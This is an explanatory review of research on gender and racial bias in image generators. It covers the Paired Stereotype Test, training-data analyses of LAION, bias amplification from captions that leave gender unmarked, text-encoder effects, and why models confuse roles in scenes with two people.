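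All four Stable Diffusion versions are old by current standards. Gupta and Brown added a small comparison with OpenAI's GPT Image 1, which they call exploratory. It covered five occupations, with one prompt and 20 images for each. GPT Image 1 showed 100% men for construction workers and 80% for programmers, compared with 97–100% for both occupations in Stable Diffusion. With so few images, the margin of error for several occupations is about 20 percentage points either way, so the comparison is weak evidence of how far commercial models have improved.

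### Two people in one picture

Most of these tests asked for one person at a time. But advertisements, textbook illustrations and film scenes often show several people, and a model that seems balanced on single portraits may not be when it assigns roles to two people.

Wan and Chang (2024), in *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, devised the Paired Stereotype Test to check this on DALL-E 3, which is now several generations old. They took 20 occupations stereotyped as male and 20 stereotyped as female, and asked for one of each in the same picture, such as a CEO on the left and an assistant on the right. They used every combination in both orders, for 800 prompts in total, and three people labeled each figure as masculine or feminine. For comparison, they generated three portraits for each occupation on its own.

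They then calculated a stereotype score:

stereotype score = 100 × (people who match the stereotype − people who don't) ÷ all people

A person counts as a match if their gender fits the stereotype for their role, as with a male CEO or a female assistant. The score is 100 if everyone matches, −100 if nobody does and 0 if half do. For occupations, it rose from 10.0 for images of one person to 47.4 for images of two.

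Wan and Chang ran a second version on organizational power, pairing a senior and a junior role in the same field, such as an accounting manager and an accounting assistant. The score rose from 4.6 to 19.0, based on 216 paired images. The effect was clearly smaller than for occupations, perhaps because the two people differed only in rank.

A score of 10 looks close to balanced, but this is misleading. Converting the scores back into percentages shows what happened:

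| Test | Women in roles stereotyped as female | Men in roles stereotyped as male | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations, one person | 75% | 35% | 10.0 |
| Occupations, two people | 72.5% | 75% | 47.4 |
| Power, one person | 69% | 36% | 4.6 |
| Power, two people | 59% | 60% | 19.0 |

When DALL-E 3 drew one person, it drew a woman 75% of the time for female-stereotyped jobs and 65% of the time for male-stereotyped jobs. The female-stereotyped jobs scored +50 and the male-stereotyped jobs −30, for an average of 10. Most of the skew toward women canceled out in the average because it counted as stereotypical in the first set of jobs and as the opposite in the second.

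When DALL-E 3 drew people in pairs, the gender split in female-stereotyped jobs hardly changed, but the share of men in male-stereotyped jobs rose from 35% to 75%. The model would draw a woman as a CEO when the CEO was alone, but it usually drew a man when the CEO had an assistant.

Better averaging would have revealed the skew toward women, but it couldn't have predicted the switch. A single-person test estimates P(woman | "CEO"), the share of CEOs shown as women when the prompt asks only for a CEO. A paired test estimates that share when the prompt also asks for an assistant, and mentioning the assistant can change whether the CEO is shown as a woman.

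Images of pairs can also show bias in who appears with whom. A model could draw women as half of all doctors and half of all patients, yet always pair doctors with patients of the same sex instead of pairing them at random. Counting doctors and patients separately would miss this pattern, so researchers have to count each combination.

Wan and Chang deliberately paired opposite stereotypes, so 47.4 is an average for such pairs, not for all pictures of two people. A prompt for a nurse with a secretary might give a quite different result. Their labels also depend on DALL-E 3 putting each person on the requested side. If it drew a male CEO and a female assistant but swapped their places, both would count against the stereotype, so the true score could be somewhat higher. They had planned to include Stable Diffusion 2, but it failed to draw two people in most of its images.

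OpenAI's efforts to reduce stereotypes, which Bianchi and colleagues had noticed in an earlier version of DALL-E, may explain why DALL-E 3 tends to draw lone professionals as women. If so, those efforts worked less well for pairs. Wan and Chang didn't test this explanation. Their own correction method, FairCritic, reduced the occupational score to 2.

### Doctors with patients, volunteers with children

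*From Paternalism to Pixels*, a later study, applied the two-person approach to medicine. The counts here are second-hand, from a summary with the same title by the consulting company OwnYourAI. The researchers generated 200 pictures of doctors with patients, half with DALL-E 3 and half with GPT Image 1. Half of each set depicted the 1960s and half the period since 2000.

In the present-day pictures, 30 of DALL-E 3's 50 doctors were women, compared with only three of 50 for GPT Image 1, OpenAI's newer model. As with SDXL, the newer model did not continue the move away from the male default here.

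Counted separately, 96% of GPT Image 1's pictures had a white doctor and 72% had a Black patient, so at least 68% must have had both. Alenichev had tried to reverse this arrangement in Midjourney, and GPT Image 1 produced it by default. DALL-E 3's present-day patients were Black in 33 of 50 pictures.

The summary also describes the typical patient as Black "and/or female", but its numbers for the present day don't support "female". Only 19 of DALL-E 3's 50 patients were women, and the percentages for GPT Image 1 imply that about five were. The racial pattern is therefore much clearer than the gender pattern, at least for patients. The summary doesn't give the prompts, so some of the result may depend on how the researchers described the doctor-patient relationship.

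In images set in the 1960s, DALL-E 3 showed only white men as doctors, and GPT Image 1 did so in 49 of 50 images. A strong skew is less surprising for that decade, when far fewer women practiced medicine. It is harder to explain historically why 76% of DALL-E 3's patients and 44% of GPT Image 1's were Black.

These results differ greatly from those for "a person". In the 2026 audit, GPT Image 1.5 drew Black people only 2.4% of the time for that prompt. The models and prompts aren't the same, so the numbers can't be compared exactly. Still, a model that almost never draws a Black person by default may draw one most of the time when asked for a patient. Testing only "a person" would wrongly suggest that such a model rarely draws Black people in any role.

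In December 2025, the Guardian reported a similar scene from Nano Banana Pro, a more capable relative of the Gemini model in the audit. For the prompt "volunteer helps children in Africa", it almost always drew a white woman surrounded by Black children. The prompt doesn't specify where the volunteer comes from, and many people who volunteer in Africa are African.

This could reflect a learned association between aid work and white women, which charity photographs might well encourage. But Gemini Flash 2.5 Image also drew a white woman in the great majority of its pictures of "a person". Nano Banana Pro may have placed a similar default person in an African setting and matched only the children to the location. Prompts such as "volunteer helps children in Norway" and "teacher helps children in Africa" would help distinguish the two explanations.

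## How much of the skew comes from the training images and captions?

Researchers need to see a model's training data to find out whether its defaults came from that data. Companies such as OpenAI and Google don't disclose the training data for their current image models, so most of the evidence comes from older open models. Early versions of Stable Diffusion and several versions of CLIP were trained on public datasets from LAION. In these models, the training images and captions predict a large part of the gender skew. Researchers haven't yet managed to measure the same link for race.

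### Who appears in LAION-400M

LAION-400M has too many pictures to label by hand, so Girrbach and colleagues started with an object detector, a program that draws a box around each person it finds. It drew about 277 million boxes. They discarded any with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because below that size software's gender labels no longer reliably match people's. About 200 million remained. One person checked 200 of the images and found the boxes correct in 82.5% of them. In 10%, the detector had boxed something that wasn't human, and in 7.5% it had missed somebody.

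To label gender, the researchers had three AI models each classify 3 million of the boxes. They kept 100,000, nearly all of them boxes on which the three models agreed, and used most of these to train a faster classifier, which then labeled all 200 million. They labeled race and ethnicity in a similar way, but first searched the captions for countries and related terms to find enough people from each group. On boxes held back from training, the classifiers matched the agreed label 97.2% of the time for gender and 87.4% for race and ethnicity. The three models had agreed on these test boxes, so ordinary boxes are probably harder to classify.

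Men appear in about 42% of the boxes and women in about 35%. In the rest, the classifier found both genders or could not determine any. White people appear in about 28%, roughly four times as many as the next largest group, Black people. The 28% looks low only because the classifier returned "unclear" for race in more than half the boxes, and more than half of the people it assigned to a group were White. In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, Garcia, Hirota and colleagues had people label a much smaller sample from another web collection, Google Conceptual Captions, and got 62.5% White and 63.6% men.

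Excluding boxes labeled unclear or mixed, men make up about 55% of the people in LAION-400M. That imbalance is far too small to explain the defaults by itself. The four versions of Stable Diffusion that Gupta and Brown tested drew men 76% of the time for a set of jobs that men and women hold in about equal numbers. The words that appear with images of men and women must therefore matter more than the number of each.

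Girrbach and colleagues searched the captions for 63 words related to crime and compared the people in the matching images with the people in the whole dataset. In the matching images, the share of men was 57% higher, the share of Black people was 51% higher and the share of Middle Eastern people was 206% higher. The shares of White and East Asian people were both 22% lower. These are relative changes, so a group that made up 2% of people in the whole dataset would make up about 6% in the matching images after a 206% increase.

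A crime word in a caption doesn't mean the picture shows a criminal. The list includes "prosecution", "warrant" and "battery", so some of the people pictured are probably lawyers or police officers, and some of the captions may be about electrical batteries. But captions describe whole images and often don't say which person is the suspect, so a model can learn to associate the word with anyone in the image.

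The researchers also looked for themes in machine-written descriptions of the people in the boxes. Poverty and hunger were among the themes most strongly associated with Black women, pregnancy and flowers with White women, and aging and management with White men. Captions also mention African countries less often than expected for their populations. Associations like these might have contributed to Stable Diffusion drawing a hut when asked for an African man with a fancy house, though Bianchi and colleagues didn't trace that picture back to the training data.

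### Predicting the pictures from the captions

Finding a skew in the data and a similar skew in the output doesn't show how closely the two are related. Girrbach and colleagues tested this for gender, using thousands of words for kinds of people:

1. They took words such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner" and kept those that appear at least 100 times in LAION-400M's captions. The larger of their two lists provided 2,261 words.
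2. For each word, they found the images with that word in the caption, kept those that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women.
3. They gave Stable Diffusion prompts such as "A picture of a sailor" until they had 100 images of exactly one person with a recognizable gender, or until they had made 500 images. They again calculated the share of women.
4. They plotted each word as a point, with its training share on one axis and its output share on the other, and found the straight line that fit the points best.

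The line gives a prediction for each word:

predicted share of women in the output = constant + slope × share of women in the training images

The usual measure of fit is R², which compares the errors of these predictions with the errors from guessing the overall average every time:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors from the line ÷ sum of squared errors from the average)

An R² of 1 means every point lies on the line, and an R² of 0 means the line predicts no better than the average. For Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, R² was 0.64 and 0.63. At 0.64, the typical error is 60% as large as it would be without any information about the training data (the square root of 1 − 0.64). So the captions predict well which words will produce mostly men, but not the exact percentage for any particular word.

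Because CLIP doesn't generate images, the researchers measured how closely it associates each word with photographs of women and men. CLIP turns words and images into lists of numbers, and cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. For each word, the researchers subtracted its average similarity to photographs of men from its average similarity to photographs of women. The share of women in the training images predicted this difference with an R² of 0.57 to 0.71, depending on which photographs they used. The fit was best for photographs from LAION-400M itself.

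These results are correlations, because Girrbach and colleagues didn't retrain a model on different data. They also had to use a stand-in for Stable Diffusion's training set. The two versions they tested were trained on parts of LAION-5B, a larger collection that they expected to contain a similar mix. They found roughly the same proportions of men and women when they labeled CC12M, another web collection, which makes the assumption more reasonable.

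Comparisons between models are some further evidence that the data is a cause. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, compared CLIP with OpenCLIP, an open version that learns by the same method from different image-caption pairs. They concluded that the source of the data is the key determinant of bias, ahead of the size of the model or the dataset. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, reached a similar conclusion from 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. Neither comparison included image generators, but CLIP is part of some of them.

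### The missing result for race

Girrbach and colleagues tried the same analysis for race and ethnicity, but the results were inconclusive because too few non-white people appeared beside each word. If 100 people appeared beside the word "plumber", in the same mix as the whole dataset, the classifier would label about 28 as White and seven as Black, and would assign no race to more than half. A couple of mistakes among the seven would change the Black share substantially, and some smaller groups might not appear at all.

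Some combinations of race and gender are rarer still. Of the 35,347 people labeled in Garcia and colleagues' study, 13,651 were White men and 823 were Black women. With those 823 spread over thousands of words for jobs and roles, most words have very few examples of Black women.

*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (2024) provides some indirect evidence on race. It compared CLIP-type models trained on 400 million LAION image-caption pairs with models trained on 2 billion. Among larger models, the bigger dataset raised the probability of labeling a photograph of a Black man as a criminal by 65%, and a Latino man by 69%. Among smaller models, it lowered these probabilities by 20% and 47%. The training data affected how the models treated race, but the effect depended on the model, so counting captions wouldn't have predicted the result.

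Researchers have therefore established a direct link between captions and generated people only for gender. A shortage of Black doctors in captioned photographs could plausibly make a model draw white ones by default, but nobody has measured this the way Girrbach and colleagues measured gender. The link also concerns only open prompts for one person. A request for a Black doctor with a white child can fail for other reasons, including role-binding errors.

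### Does the model exaggerate its data?

R² can be high even when the percentages differ. If a model drew exactly half as many women for every word as its training images contained, all the points would lie on a line and R² would be 1. Girrbach and colleagues saw signs of exaggeration in their plots, where Stable Diffusion's percentages seemed more extreme than those in the data, and many words that mostly accompanied women in training still produced mostly men.

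Seshadri, Singh and Elazar studied this exaggeration directly in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*. They defined amplification as how much further the output is from an even split than the training data is:

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage in the training images. The vertical bars mean that only the distance from 50 counts, not its direction. For the engineers mentioned earlier, with 25% women in the training images and 10% in the output, the amplification is

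|10 − 50| − |25 − 50| = 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points

Those percentages are only an illustration, and the full results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 are more lopsided. Women were 20.6% of the engineers in the training images and between 0% and 2.6% of those in the generated images, depending on the prompt, an amplification of 18 to 20.6 percentage points.

The researchers repeated the comparison for 62 occupations. They wrote four open prompts for each, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and generated 500 images per prompt. To get the training percentage, they sampled 500 images whose captions mentioned the occupation. Amplification averaged 12.57 points.

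This is puzzling, because training rewards a model for matching its data. If a quarter of the engineers in the data were women, a model that made only a tenth of them women would do worse in training. Seshadri and colleagues found that the way people write captions explains most of the discrepancy.

### Captions that don't mention gender

People often mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68% of captions for female mechanics indicated the mechanic's gender, through a word such as "female", a pronoun or a first name, compared with only 30% of captions for male mechanics.

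This makes the images whose captions omit gender more stereotyped than the whole set. Women were 17.6% of the mechanics in the training images, or 176 out of every 1,000. At the rates above, the captions would omit gender for about 56 of those 176 women and 577 of the 824 men. Women would then be only 9% of the mechanics in images whose captions omit gender, half their share of all mechanics.

A prompt such as "a photo of a mechanic" doesn't specify gender, so it most closely matches training captions that don't either. Most of the images with those captions show men. Comparing the model's output with the images for all mechanic captions, including those that specify gender, therefore makes the model seem to exaggerate the skew in its training data more than it does.

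Seshadri and colleagues tested this explanation by making the captions and prompts more alike. First they left out captions that indicated gender. Separately, they searched for captions that resembled the prompts in wording and content. This helped with words that have several meanings, such as "president", which in captions often referred to the head of a company or club, whereas Stable Diffusion usually drew a national leader. Finally, they used the training captions as prompts.

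| Training captions compared with the output | Prompts | Average amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Any that mention the occupation | Four open prompts | 12.57 points |
| Only those that don't indicate gender | Four open prompts | 8.66 points |
| Those most similar to the prompt | Four open prompts | 6.76 points |
| Those most similar that also don't indicate gender | Four open prompts | 4.35 points |
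| Any that mention the occupation | The captions themselves | 0.68 points |
| Only those that don't indicate gender | The captions themselves | 2.05 points |

The figure of 0.68 makes the model look slightly better than it should. More than half the captions indicated a gender, and Stable Diffusion drew that gender 98.4% of the time, so those images are little help in measuring its skew when the prompt leaves gender open. The 2.05 is a better measure of that, and it is still only a sixth of the original 12.57. Rewording the captions before using them as prompts raised it only slightly, to 2.49, so the model wasn't simply reproducing memorized pictures.

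The researchers also excluded from the average any occupation that leaned toward women in the data and toward men in the output, or the other way around, because their formula ignores direction and can't distinguish a stronger skew from a reversed one. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, nine of the 62 occupations reversed for all four prompts. Supervisors, for example, were 65.2% women in the training images but at most 18.3% in the output. Surgeons went from 30.2% women in the data to 82.5% for two of the prompts, although a third prompt gave 15.6%. Unmarked captions might explain why a model draws fewer female engineers than expected, but it is harder to see how they would make a mostly male group of surgeons mostly female.

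Whatever the reason, a person who types "an engineer" still gets a smaller share of women than appears in the training photographs of engineers. The explanation matters mainly to anyone trying to change the default, because balancing the pictures without changing the captions would leave much of the skew in place. Suppose a developer collected 500 pictures of female mechanics and 500 of male ones, with captions that mentioned gender at the same rates as before. The captions that didn't mention gender would cover 160 women and 350 men, so women would be only 31% of the mechanics in the images whose captions most resemble an open prompt.

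Unmarked captions may also account for part of what Girrbach and colleagues couldn't predict. They counted marked and unmarked captions together. If writers tend to mention whichever gender is rarer in a job, the unmarked captions will be more one-sided than the full set, and an open prompt will give more extreme percentages, as their plots seemed to show. Repeating their analysis with only unmarked captions would test this. Neither study measured whether people mention race in the same uneven way.

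### The text encoder's contribution

Stable Diffusion's text encoder comes from a version of CLIP that OpenAI trained on data it hasn't released. Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell apart what the generator learned from LAION and what it inherited from this encoder. They also kept guidance at its default setting, so they can't say how much of the remaining skew comes from the guidance setting.

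The encoder has a gender skew of its own. *Bias Begets Bias* (2024) compared CLIP's encoding of a job with its encodings of the same job for a man and a woman. "Firefighter" had a cosine similarity of 0.971 with "male firefighter" and 0.919 with "female firefighter". For "doctor", the figures were 0.962 and 0.947. These differences look small, but their effect on a picture can't be judged from the similarity scores alone.

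In *FAIRT2V*, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2026) calculated how strongly CLIP's encodings of 16 occupations leaned toward men or women, then generated 100 videos from an open prompt for each of four of those occupations. The videos matched the encoder's leanings, showing mostly men as CEOs and doctors and mostly women as nurses and teachers. The researchers concluded that the encoder is the primary source of the bias.

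That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. It rests on only four occupations, all with familiar stereotypes. The video generator's own training material probably associated nurses with women too, so the videos might have looked much the same with a neutral encoder. Zhong and colleagues did reduce the skew by changing only the encoded prompt, but this doesn't show that the encoded prompt caused the skew. Adding the word "woman" to a prompt also changes the output, wherever the original skew came from.

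Many newer generators process prompts with a language model, which may be another source of bias. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) tested eight generators, four that use a language model and four that use older kinds of text encoder. The four with language models had more skewed output, and Qwen-Image had the most skewed. Since the generators also learned from different images, the comparison can't show that the language model was responsible.

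A second test by Park and colleagues is more informative because it used the same models throughout. Developers usually give the language model a system prompt, a standing instruction on how to interpret what users write. When the researchers removed it, the encoded versions of open prompts had weaker gender associations. The training images hadn't changed, so they can't account for the difference. The researchers also converted the encoded prompts back into words, which matched the gender of the people in the images 64% of the time. If 70% of both the texts and the images were male, chance alone would produce 58% agreement.

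### When a machine writes the captions

Image generators no longer learn only from web captions. Developers often have an AI model write new captions that describe each picture in more detail. *i1* (2026), an openly published recipe for building an image generator, uses the AI model Qwen3-VL to write five captions for every picture. Its developers found that several captions per image gave better results than one, especially when they had fewer images.

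Such captions could weaken the pattern that Seshadri and colleagues found. If a captioning model wrote "a man" or "a woman" for every mechanic, hardly any captions would leave out gender, and the omission would no longer be a sign that the mechanic was male. The generator would have few examples of what to produce when a prompt doesn't specify gender, so its default might depend on something else, such as the text encoder.

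Captioning models aren't necessarily that consistent, though. Girrbach and colleagues print four sample captions from the model they used to describe people in LAION-400M. Two describe the person as a woman, and the other two use only "person" or "individual". Four examples are too few to reveal a pattern, but they show that a machine can also mention gender for some people and omit it for others.

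A captioning model can also add its own stereotypes. *From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2024) compared short, human-written captions of photographs in the COCO dataset with three sets of longer, AI-assisted captions of the same photographs. The AI-assisted captions gave the wrong gender for 1.4% to 3.2% of people. One described a man sitting on a couch behind a girl at a table, though there was no man in the picture.

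To measure stereotyping, the researchers trained one program to guess a person's gender from the AI-assisted captions and another to guess it from the human ones. If the first program guesses better, the AI-assisted captions contain more gendered detail. The first program's advantage was 17.4 points for the longest captions, which averaged 166 words or word fragments, and only 1.2 points for the shortest, which averaged 17. The three sets of AI-assisted captions also came from different AI systems, so longer captions aren't necessarily more stereotyped, but they give a model more room to add assumptions.

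Hirota and colleagues then trained a captioning model on each set and report that this increased gender bias by an average of 30.9%. For the longest captions, however, the stereotyping score fell from 17.4 to 14.3, while the gap in how completely the captions listed the objects around men and around women grew from 24.9 to 30.5.

Their experiment tested models that describe pictures rather than draw them. Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, came somewhat closer by combining the two kinds. One model drew a person, another described the picture, the first drew a new picture from that description, and the cycle repeated. The people tended to become younger over the rounds. When the subject was an emotion, such as happiness, they also became more likely to look like women. This shows that a description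 can carry a skew from one picture to the next, or add to it, even when the description is supposed to cover only what the person is doing or feeling. But Dogan and colleagues used the descriptions as prompts and didn't train a generator on them.

A direct test would be to train two copies of a generator on the same pictures, one with web captions and one with machine-written captions, and compare the people they draw by default. A search for recent work found no such study, so it is hard to say whether the move to machine-written captions has made the defaults better or worse. *TextTeacher* (2026), which uses machine-written captions to train image-recognition models, warns that bias passed on this way may be difficult to detect. Counting words in web captions, as Girrbach and colleagues did, would not detect it.

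### Newer models and undisclosed data

Findings about LAION may not apply to newer generators, even open ones. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) tested six open models on hospital occupations. Qwen-Image and SDXL produced mostly men, while FLUX.1-dev produced women in most roles. Their defaults should have been more similar if all generators learned the same associations from the web and reproduced them in the same way.

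The two commercial models that Balestri audited, one from Google and one from OpenAI, had opposite gender defaults. The companies may have used different photographs, captioned similar photographs differently, adjusted the models after the main training or added instructions that users can't see. An outsider with only the finished images can't tell which of these explains the difference.

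## Why can a model that can draw each person fail to draw them together?

Midjourney could draw a Black African doctor or a white child, but not the doctor treating the child, although the prompts stated what both people should look like. The presumably small number of photographs of that scene is a poor explanation on its own, because generators can often produce an astronaut riding a horse, which nobody has photographed.

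Image models fail more often as prompts add requirements, but that doesn't fully explain this failure either. In *ConceptMix*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) gave eight models prompts that combined one object with an increasing number of extra requirements, such as a color, a texture or a second object. Several models succeeded less than 25% of the time with three extra requirements and less than 10% with four. Even DALL-E 3, the best of the eight, did poorly with five. But a white doctor treating Black children involves as many requirements as a Black doctor treating white children, and Midjourney sometimes drew the white doctor when prompted for the opposite.

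The difficulty seems to lie in this particular arrangement of people. The cause could be the roles each group fills in the training pictures, a text encoder that mixes up the two descriptions, or guidance. Most of the evidence comes from open models or small experimental ones, and much of it concerns icons, animals and household objects, not people.

### Who appears in which role

Chang and colleagues describe a scene as a set of roles and the things that fill them. In the scene Alenichev wanted, a Black person fills the role of doctor and a white person fills the role of patient. Swapping their roles gives a different scene with the same contents. To draw the right scene, a generator has to infer each person's role from the wording of the prompt and then translate it into a position and a pose.

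Chang and colleagues suspected that generators fail at this when the training data shows things only in their usual roles. They defined two measures to test this. Completeness is the share of groups (or objects, or animals) that ever appear in a given role:

completeness of a role = groups that appear in the role at least once ÷ all groups

Balance measures how evenly one group's appearances are spread over the roles:

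balance of a group = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …) ÷ log(number of roles)

Here p₁ is the share of the group's appearances in role 1, p₂ the share in role 2, and so on. The sum is the entropy of the group's roles, and dividing by the logarithm keeps the result between 0 and 1. To score a whole dataset, the researchers average completeness over the roles and balance over the groups, giving more weight to the roles and groups that appear more often.

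Take some invented counts. A dataset shows a group 100 times in medical scenes, 95 times as the patient and 5 times as the doctor. With two roles and logarithms to base 2, the balance is

−(0.95 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.05) ÷ 1 ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29

An 80/20 split would score 0.72 and an even split would score 1. Completeness would be the same for both, because it falls only when the group never appears as a doctor.

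Chang and colleagues trained small diffusion models from scratch so that they could control which pictures the models learned from. The models first learned to draw single icons, then learned from pictures of two icons, one above the other, with captions such as "a book is on top of a cup". The test used pairs that had not appeared in training, though the models could draw each icon alone.

When some icons had never appeared in one of the two positions during training, accuracy on new pairs never reached 100%, and with smaller sets of icons it leveled off below 50%. Accuracy suffered less when every icon had appeared in both positions but some were usually on top. In that case, models trained on a small set of icons made more mistakes, and increasing the number of icons helped. Covering both positions mattered more than training on a larger share of the possible pairs, since some models did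 better than others that had trained on many more pairs.

The researchers also varied the wording separately from the pictures. For example, a book can be on top in half the pictures but always come first in the caption, as in "a book is on top of a cup" and "a book is at the bottom of a cup." Skewed word order mostly delayed learning. Unless the set of icons was very small, the models eventually reached perfect or nearly perfect accuracy.

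Results on photographs were less tidy. Chang and colleagues used pictures of 15 household objects side by side and trained models on different selections from 308 photographs:

| Completeness of the two positions | Balance | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 50% | 63% | 18.8% |
| 80% and 73% | 77% | 19.5% |
| 87% and 87% | 75% | 25.9% |
| 100% and 100% | 73% | 10.2% |
| 100% and 100% | 88% | 28.5% |
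| 100% and 100% | 100% | 48.6% |

The complete and perfectly balanced selection clearly gave the best result, but the worst result also came from a complete selection, so balance may matter more here than it did for the icons. There were so few objects and photographs that the differences in the middle of the table deserve little weight. When only the wording was skewed, accuracy stayed between 57% and 67%. The most common mistake was to draw the right two objects in the wrong order. Of the images that the researchers sorted by type of error, 42% had this mistake and 14% were correct.

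Ordinary captioned photographs are far from balanced. In Flickr30k, a public collection, captions that describe one thing above another have an average visual balance of 0.36. An object with that score is in the same position about 93% of the time. This makes some sense, since some arrangements, such as a person sitting on a chair, are much more common than the reverse.

The experiments are strong evidence that missing roles can cause this kind of failure, because the researchers changed only the training data. They are weaker evidence about Midjourney because it could already draw Black African doctors, so its training data probably included Black people in that role.

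Both measures are also calculated for one group at a time, so they can miss a pattern in who appears with whom. For example, a set of clinic photographs could contain 500 with a Black doctor and a Black child and 500 with a white doctor and a white child. Completeness and balance would both be perfect, even though no pair is mixed. A model could learn from these photographs that the doctor and child are always the same race. The icon experiments didn't test data like this.

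### When the reverse scene is common

Image generators have had trouble depicting relations between things for years. In *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, Conwell and Ullman (2022) asked 169 people to judge DALL-E 2's pictures of 15 basic relations, and only about 22% of the pictures matched the prompts. One explanation for later failures is that generators replace a rare scene with a common one that has the same parts.

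Malakouti and Kovashka (2025), in *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested this with ten actions, including chasing, feeding and carrying. For each, they requested a familiar scene, such as a cat chasing a mouse, and its reverse. They used another AI model to score how well each picture matched the prompt and how well it matched the prompt with the roles swapped. Bias is the difference:

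bias = match with the reversed prompt − match with the actual prompt

A positive score means the picture looks more like the wrong scene. For the unusual requests, all five models had positive scores, from 10.1 points for AuraFlow2 to 23.1 for SDXL, with DALL-E 3 at 16.0. For the familiar scenes, all five had strongly negative scores.

Some of the researchers' examples involve people, such as a boy feeding a woman and a scientist carrying a firefighter, and models often drew the more familiar arrangement instead. None of the requests specified race, but they have the same structure as Alenichev's prompts.

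Malakouti and Kovashka argue that Chang and colleagues overemphasize rarity, because models that failed on "mouse chasing cat" could draw "mouse chasing boy", which is also rare. They think models fail on the first prompt because pictures of cats chasing mice are common and replace the requested scene, whereas boys seldom chase mice, so the second prompt has no familiar scene to replace it.

The mouse and the boy are a striking example but weak evidence, and a more systematic study gave mixed results. In *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance*, Lovering and Pavlick (2023) used software to count who does what to whom in about 1.3 billion LAION captions. In these counts, a woman carries a child 1,536 times and a child carries a woman twice. They then used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate one picture for each of 769 such scenes, and five people rated how well each picture matched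 its prompt, from 0 to 1.

Scenes that were more common in the captions were rated higher. Among scenes whose reverse never appeared in the captions, a tenfold increase in captions describing the requested scene went with a rating 0.31 higher. Of the 26 scenes with more than 100 captions, 18 succeeded.

The effect of the reverse scene was less clear. When both versions appeared in the captions and the prompt asked for the more common one, a tenfold increase in the rarer one was associated with a rating 0.40 lower. When the prompt asked for the rarer version, the drop was only 0.11 and not statistically significant. When the requested scene had never appeared, the drop was 0.06. This is surprising because a familiar alternative should do the most harm when the requested scene is rare. Lovering and Pavlick found no strong evidence that "horse riding astronaut" fails because "astronaut riding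 horse" is common.

Lovering and Pavlick found that, for scenes that had never appeared in the captions, ratings were lower if the captions usually showed the prompt's subject being acted on, whoever was performing the action. A ball chasing a dog may be hard to draw because balls rarely chase anything. This fits Chang and colleagues' account better than the idea of a competing scene. However, they didn't change the training data, and their software could find a subject, verb and object in only about a tenth of the captions.

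Malakouti and Kovashka trained SDXL on extra pictures of the unusual chaser with other targets and the unusual target with other chasers, and its bias fell from 23.1 points to 7.9. This shows that training on the separate roles can help with a new pairing, but it doesn't settle the disagreement, because the same pictures would help if the problem were missing roles.

Balancing a pair directly can have side effects. In *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024), researchers gave SDXL a balanced set of pictures of cats chasing mice and mice chasing cats. For "a mouse chasing a cat", images with a missing animal fell from 12 to 4, but images with the roles reversed rose from 2 to 6. Perhaps drawing both animals more often gave the model more chances to swap them.

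The same study showed that even a plausible scene can be difficult for DALL-E 3. The model correctly drew a dog chasing a cat in 21 of 30 images, but it was much less accurate when asked for a cat chasing a dog.

### When words affect the wrong person

The two descriptions may also get mixed up before image generation begins. CLIP, the text encoder in early versions of Stable Diffusion, could learn to match pictures with captions without relying much on word order. If a picture shows a dog beside a red car, the words "dog", "red" and "car" are usually enough to identify its caption, because few other captions contain the same words in a different order. Critics therefore describe CLIP as treating a caption like a bag of words.

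Chang and colleagues tested how much information about position the encoded text keeps. They trained a small classifier to tell from the encoding of a noun, such as "book" in "a book is on top of a cup", whether the object was on the top or the bottom. With CLIP's encodings, it was right about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A larger version of CLIP didn't help. With encodings from T5, a language model, accuracy was between 93% and nearly 100%, even on nouns the classifier hadn't trained on.

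CLIP's score is probably less damning than it looks, because CLIP processes text from left to right and a word's encoding can reflect only what comes before it. The encoding of "book" can't contain its position, because "on top of" comes later, but the encoding of "cup" can. A classifier that guessed for the first noun and was always right about the second would score exactly 75%. T5 doesn't have this problem because its encodings reflect the words on both sides.

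Left-to-right processing can also carry information from earlier words into the encoding of a later one. *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)* (2024) found that when Stable Diffusion was given "a cat and a dog", the encoding of "dog" activated parts of the picture for both animals, while the encoding of "cat" activated only the cat. In tests with two objects, 67.5% of the images had something missing and 20.25% had a mixture of the two. The first object in the prompt had a 2.3-fold advantage over the second.

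In a prompt for a Black African doctor and a white child, the encoding of "child" could pick up some of the meaning of "Black African". In one picture Axbom generated with Stable Diffusion, the child wore the doctor's white coat and stethoscope, so details can end up on the wrong person. His test can't show whether the text encoder caused this.

CLIP may retain more about who has which attribute than its reputation suggests. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) found that the text and image encoders each preserve which attribute belongs to which object, but that this information is lost when CLIP compares their outputs. Applying a linear transformation to the encoded text recovered much of it. Stable Diffusion uses only CLIP's text encoder and skips the comparison, so the information may well reach the image generator, which then has to learn to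 use it.

A better text encoder doesn't fully solve the problem, though. Chang and colleagues used T5 in their main icon experiments, and the models still failed when roles were missing from the training pictures. In Malakouti and Kovashka's test, Stable Diffusion 3, which uses T5 alongside CLIP, still produced pictures that resembled the reversed scene more than the requested one. Its bias was 17.2 points, only moderately better than SDXL's 23.1. Encoder mix-ups probably contribute to failures in some models, but they can't be the only cause.

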